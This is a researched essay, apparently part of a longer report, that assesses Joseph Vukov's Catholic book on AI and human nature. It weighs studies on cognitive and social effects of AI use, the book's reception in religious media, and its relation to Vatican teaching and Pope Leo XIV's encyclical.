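In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 54 people, who wrote essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine, and a third no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals from different parts of the scalp are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them accurately. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and the former ChatGPT users still had reduced connectivity when they wrote unaided. The researchers call the suspected long-term harm "cognitive debt".

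Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the experiment needed about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as it had. They point out that the original researchers counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a less active brain. The search-engine group could quote their essays about as well as the people without tools, which is odd if relying on outside help builds up cognitive debt. The fourth session also reused essay topics, so practice may have affected its results.

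The experiment found that people remember less of an essay they did not compose and feel it is less their own, which is hardly surprising and does not establish lasting damage. A teacher can still reasonably care about this, since the point of most student essays is what the student retains.

Larger studies give more reason to worry about that. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they remembered less on later supervised tests. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes during the decade may have contributed.

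The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* tests the thank-you note example more directly. Scott Claessens and two colleagues ran six studies in which 3,935 British people judged others who used AI for various tasks. Participants saw people who used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They were far less critical of people who used it for computer code or a schedule. This fits Vukov's division between tasks to keep and tasks to hand over quite well, although the studies measured impressions of the sender, not effects on real friendships.

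Neither being honest about using AI nor having a good reason to use it removed the penalty. Similarly, in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), readers treated messages labelled as partly AI-written as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Senders therefore have a reason to hide their AI use, which gives everyone else more reason to be suspicious. As *PAUSE* notes, once any message could be AI-written, all personal writing becomes a weaker sign of sincerity. Even if Cousin Magnus writes every word himself, his relatives may still wonder whether he used AI. Resisting AI privately is good for him, but it can't restore their trust unless they know about it.

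### What about people with no friend to ask?

Using AI as a companion replaces more of a friendship than asking it for a book recommendation does. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on an online survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have had human friends too.

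Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The survey better supports Vukov's emphasis on physical presence. Young people with stronger in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness. This is also only a correlation, and less lonely people may find it easier to make friends in person.

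Vukov's advice to ask a friend assumes that the reader has one. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship in the survey stood out for having no trusted adult outside the family. A lonely sixteen-year-old can resist by deleting a chatbot, but she needs a teacher, a coach or a neighbour to become the trusted adult she lacks.

### Employers, armies and AI companies

Even people who are free to choose how they use AI may find that choice harder over time. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, asks how students can regulate their use if it gradually weakens the abilities they need to regulate it. More senior students and those with more AI experience were not automatically more responsible users. The researchers raise such a decline only as a possibility, but that possibility is a good reason to set personal rules early.

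Many of the people AI affects don't get to choose whether it is used. Vukov's column mentions hospitals that use AI to decide which patients to treat first, and an emergency room patient is in no position to object. An employee may lose her job if she refuses the software her employer requires, and civilians have no say in how an army picks its targets.

Vukov has grown more worried since 2024 because AI has spread into work and warfare. In the 2026 interview he also said that the technology industry has power, money and influence that in some ways exceed those of nation states. Yet when Crux Now asked how difficult it had become to stay human, he again advised people to consider carefully where to invite AI into their lives. "We can't always say yes to everything that's offered to us," he said. That is sensible advice about Amazon, but most people cannot decline an employer's software or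 an army's weapons.

The book calls for legal limits as well as private choices, and in the 2025 lecture Vukov said that putting the poor first matters especially in social and political decisions. In an article for the magazine America, he and a co-author noted that the Vatican had made few specific recommendations about AI and urged Pope Francis to make some. But his examples of resistance are much more detailed than his proposals for law or policy.

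Personal choices matter more when the person making them has authority over others. A hospital director can require a doctor to review every AI triage decision, and a university can turn down a grading tool. Similarly, a bishop could apply Vukov's rule against AI-written homilies to every priest in his diocese.

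## How did reviewers and Catholic outlets receive the book?

New City Press printed three endorsements in the book's opening pages. Kevin Vann, the Catholic bishop of Orange in California, complains that conversation about AI tends to turn into slogans, and praises Vukov for being so readable. Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, calls the book "a philosophical page-turner". Christopher Baglow, who runs a science and religion programme at the University of Notre Dame, calls it wise.

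All three endorsers use the word "enjoyable", and none mentions functionalism or the soul. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so this praise is weak evidence of the book's quality. The endorsers agree that the writing is good, which readers can check in the free first chapter. Some of the other early support also came from sources with ties to the book or its author. Baglow's institute at Notre Dame publishes Church Life Journal, which ran the excerpt on the experience machine. The dean who called the book "insightful" in an announcement from Loyola University Chicago heads the college where Vukov teaches.

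### The interviews

The most widely printed interview with Vukov appeared in the Brooklyn Catholic newspaper The Tablet, in Crux, and in the Catholic Herald as *Rise of AI is ‘evangelical moment’ for Catholicism* (August 2024). The Tablet presents the interview as its own and the Herald credits Crux, but Vukov's answers match almost word for word, so the versions count as one interview.

The interview has five questions, and none raises an objection. The first is about what separates us from AI in Catholic tradition, and it assumes that something does. Vukov called the rise of AI an "evangelical moment", a chance for Catholics to offer other people something useful from their tradition. He praised Pope Francis for getting ahead of the subject instead of reacting to other people's ideas. He guessed that AI would turn out rather like social media, which can be toxic and divisive but can also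 do good.

If he is right about the evangelical moment, people outside the Catholic Church should find the Catholic view attractive. Nearly all the coverage appeared in religious media, so it can't show whether they do. BYUradio's *How do we stay human in a world of AI?* (2025), a half-hour episode of the programme *In Good Faith*, reached beyond Catholics. But Brigham Young University belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose scripture defines the soul as the spirit and the body together, so the programme's listeners were already closer to the Catholic view than most.

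The Jesuit podcast AMDG released a 49-minute episode with Vukov, *Does AI Make You Less Human?*, in September 2024. In the introduction, the host recalls all the broadcasters who revealed that ChatGPT had written their opening lines, and promises that his own clunky writing is human. He then points out that the audience had wondered for a second, a small example of the Cousin Magnus problem. The episode also covers the more reassuring idea that a machine can write human-sounding text without eroding our humanity. AMDG describes the episode as "a fun conversation" and mentions no disagreement. By April 2026, interest had moved to work and politics. *Interview with Joseph Vukov*, from the Substack podcast musicallyspeaking (2026), is about AI and Catholic social teaching, the Church's thought on economic and political life.

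In *Artificial intelligence*, a feature for the Catholic website Aleteia, Barber (2024) came closest to a hard question when she asked Vukov whether people should worry about AI becoming conscious. He said he wasn't particularly concerned, because an AI is not embodied as humans are and any consciousness it achieved would "by definition" not be comparable to ours.

This does not settle the worry, because a conscious AI might be able to suffer without being comparable to us. Octopuses, for example, have bodies and nervous systems very unlike ours, yet British law has treated them as sentient since 2022. Vukov's wording also leaves open that an AI could have some kind of consciousness, whereas Loyola's summary of the book states that AI lacks subjective experience. A follow-up question might have cleared this up, but Barber moved on to his other, "less flashy" concerns: how open companies are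 about training their models, AI content that nobody can detect, and the temptation to use AI more than is healthy.

Vukov also told Barber that AI is most effective for experts. He compared it to a thesaurus, which makes an expert writer better and an amateur worse. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had already found evidence against this for writing. In a 2023 experiment published in *Science*, they gave workplace writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained the most. Vukov's claim is more plausible in medicine, another of his examples, because an amateur often can't tell when AI's answer is wrong.

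Vukov's forecast of how quickly AI would spread was too cautious. He told Barber that AI would take "a decade or two" to work its way into daily life, but within two years he told Crux that it was clearly entering every sector of society.

### Did anyone criticise the book?

Andrew Gustafson of Creighton University, a Jesuit school, reviewed Vukov's book for the journal *International Studies in Catholic Education* in May 2025. Creighton's public record of the three-page review includes no summary or verdict.

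Gustafson's is the only scholarly review that is easy to find. There are also half a dozen interviews and reports of two lectures. The CatholicPhilly report gets the book's title wrong. Most of the public response is promotion or friendly conversation, with very little criticism. That is normal for a short paperback from a small religious press, and it does not mean that critics read the book and had no objections. Vukov rejects functionalism, but none of the interviewers presented the case for it to him.

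### How close is the book to Vatican teaching?

The Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence, in 2025, seven months after the book. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it, and Pope Francis approved it. Much of it resembles Vukov's argument. The Vatican objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, while in AI the word covers only the ability to produce suitable responses, however the machine arrives at them. The note gives the Turing test as an example of this narrow sense. Like Vukov, the Vatican teaches that soul and body form a single nature, and that an unborn child or an unconscious patient has full human dignity.

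Vukov and the Vatican differ over functionalism. The Vatican warns against a "functionalist perspective", by which it means valuing people for the work they can do. A functionalist about the mind can still believe that a patient who will never work again matters as much as her surgeon. The Vatican also criticises judging intelligence by responses alone, but that view is closer to behaviourism. Neither criticism applies to functionalism about the mind, which Vukov has to refute in the second step of his argument, where he claims that rival views can't explain what AI lacks.

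The note doesn't support Vukov's first step either. He begins with the feeling that what AI makes lacks something, while the Vatican begins with the belief that God created people in his image and works out what follows for intelligence. A Catholic can take the note as good authority for Vukov's view of human nature, but it gives a reader without that faith little new reason to accept that view.

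The Vatican rates AI's abilities more highly than Vukov, who called ChatGPT's essays "solidly B-level" and thought less of its poetry. The Vatican's note grants that AI often rivals or surpasses people in how quickly and skillfully it produces text and images, and that it can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. But the note also describes AI systems as typically "narrow", each with a limited job, which was already a poor description of chatbots in January 2025. It is inconsistent about whether AI's limits are permanent, saying in one place that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment and in another that AI is "fundamentally confined" to a logical and mathematical framework. Vukov is inconsistent in the same way, saying "right now" in his interview and "inevitably" in his book.

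The Vatican is stricter than Vukov about how people use AI. Vukov told The Tablet that he sees no red lines in everyday use, but in its note the Vatican calls passing an AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes a "grave ethical violation" and considers it immoral to use AI to deceive people in education or relationships. By that standard, Cousin Magnus does wrong if he lets his relatives believe he composed a message that ChatGPT wrote. For Vukov, Magnus mainly misses a chance to stop and think about his relatives. The positions are compatible, since the Vatican is condemning deception and Vukov is talking about use, but the Vatican's rule is much easier to apply.

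The note also covers public questions in more depth than Vukov, whose advice on them is thin. It says that humans must remain responsible for decisions made with AI, with someone accountable at every stage. It expresses concern that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications, and it repeats Francis's call for a ban on weapons that choose and strike targets without human intervention. In *America*, Vukov and his co-author had asked Francis for more specific recommendations. The note's are more specific, though it leaves the drafting of laws to others.

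A shared source is a simpler explanation for the note's agreement with Vukov's book than direct influence. The sentence about soul and body forming a single nature comes from the Catechism, which the Church published in 1992 and which Vukov also cites. Vukov's Vatican research group is part of the Centre for Digital Culture, which belongs to one of the two departments behind the note. The note also refers readers to the group's book on AI, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, so the drafters evidently knew the group's work, but that isn't evidence that they knew Vukov's own book.

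In one case, Vukov probably did the borrowing. His November 2025 lecture lists what makes up human intelligence, and the list closely follows the Vatican's note, published ten months earlier. The note has sections on embodiment, relationality and the relationship with truth, in that order. Just before them, it defines "rational" to include "willing, loving, choosing, and desiring".

### Babel and Jerusalem

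Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter that carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the letter is about "safeguarding the human person", and Leo signed it on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical defending the rights of industrial workers. The Vatican published the new letter ten days later.

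In June, Crux Now said that Vukov's remarks from 2024 and the encyclical echo each other, quoting his remark that AI may be humanlike in some ways but is "a far cry from what actually makes us human". The judgement is fair, but almost any Catholic theologian would have agreed with that remark in 2024, and Crux did not compare it with any passage of the encyclical.

A closer parallel between Vukov and Leo also does not show that Vukov influenced him. St. John's University reported that in his 2025 lecture, Vukov compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which had forced the Church to confront the dignity of workers, and said that AI calls for a renewed defence of the human person. Six months later, Leo made the same comparison through the date he chose for his encyclical. But he had already made it in May 2025, when he told the cardinals why he had chosen his name.

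Vukov welcomed the encyclical. When Crux's interviewer mentioned videos of students booing graduation speakers who brought up AI, Vukov said the Church could now speak to those students, take their concerns seriously and help them understand what they were booing. He also liked Leo's decision to work with Christopher Olah of Anthropic, who isn't a Christian. He took it as a sign that Leo was writing for all people of goodwill, including those in Silicon Valley who shape the technology.

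Vukov told Crux Now that he most loved a pair of biblical images. In the story of Babel, pride leads people to build a tower that Vukov called a monument to their own egos. Nehemiah, by contrast, brings people together to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem after the exile in Babylon. Vukov concluded that building things, including new technology, is fine so long as it serves the common good and the worship of God.

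He reversed the order of events when he said that the people rebuilt the walls because the temple would be rebuilt afterward. In the Bible, the temple is rebuilt first, and historians usually date its completion to about seventy years before Nehemiah arrived. His point about worship still holds, because the walls protected a city that already had its temple.

The image also suggests that AI's builders need more than good intentions. Nehemiah 3 lists who repaired each stretch of wall, including priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers, and a district ruler working alongside his daughters. The people who would live behind the wall built it themselves. A company could sincerely aim at the common good and still build AI without giving the people who must live with it any part in the work.
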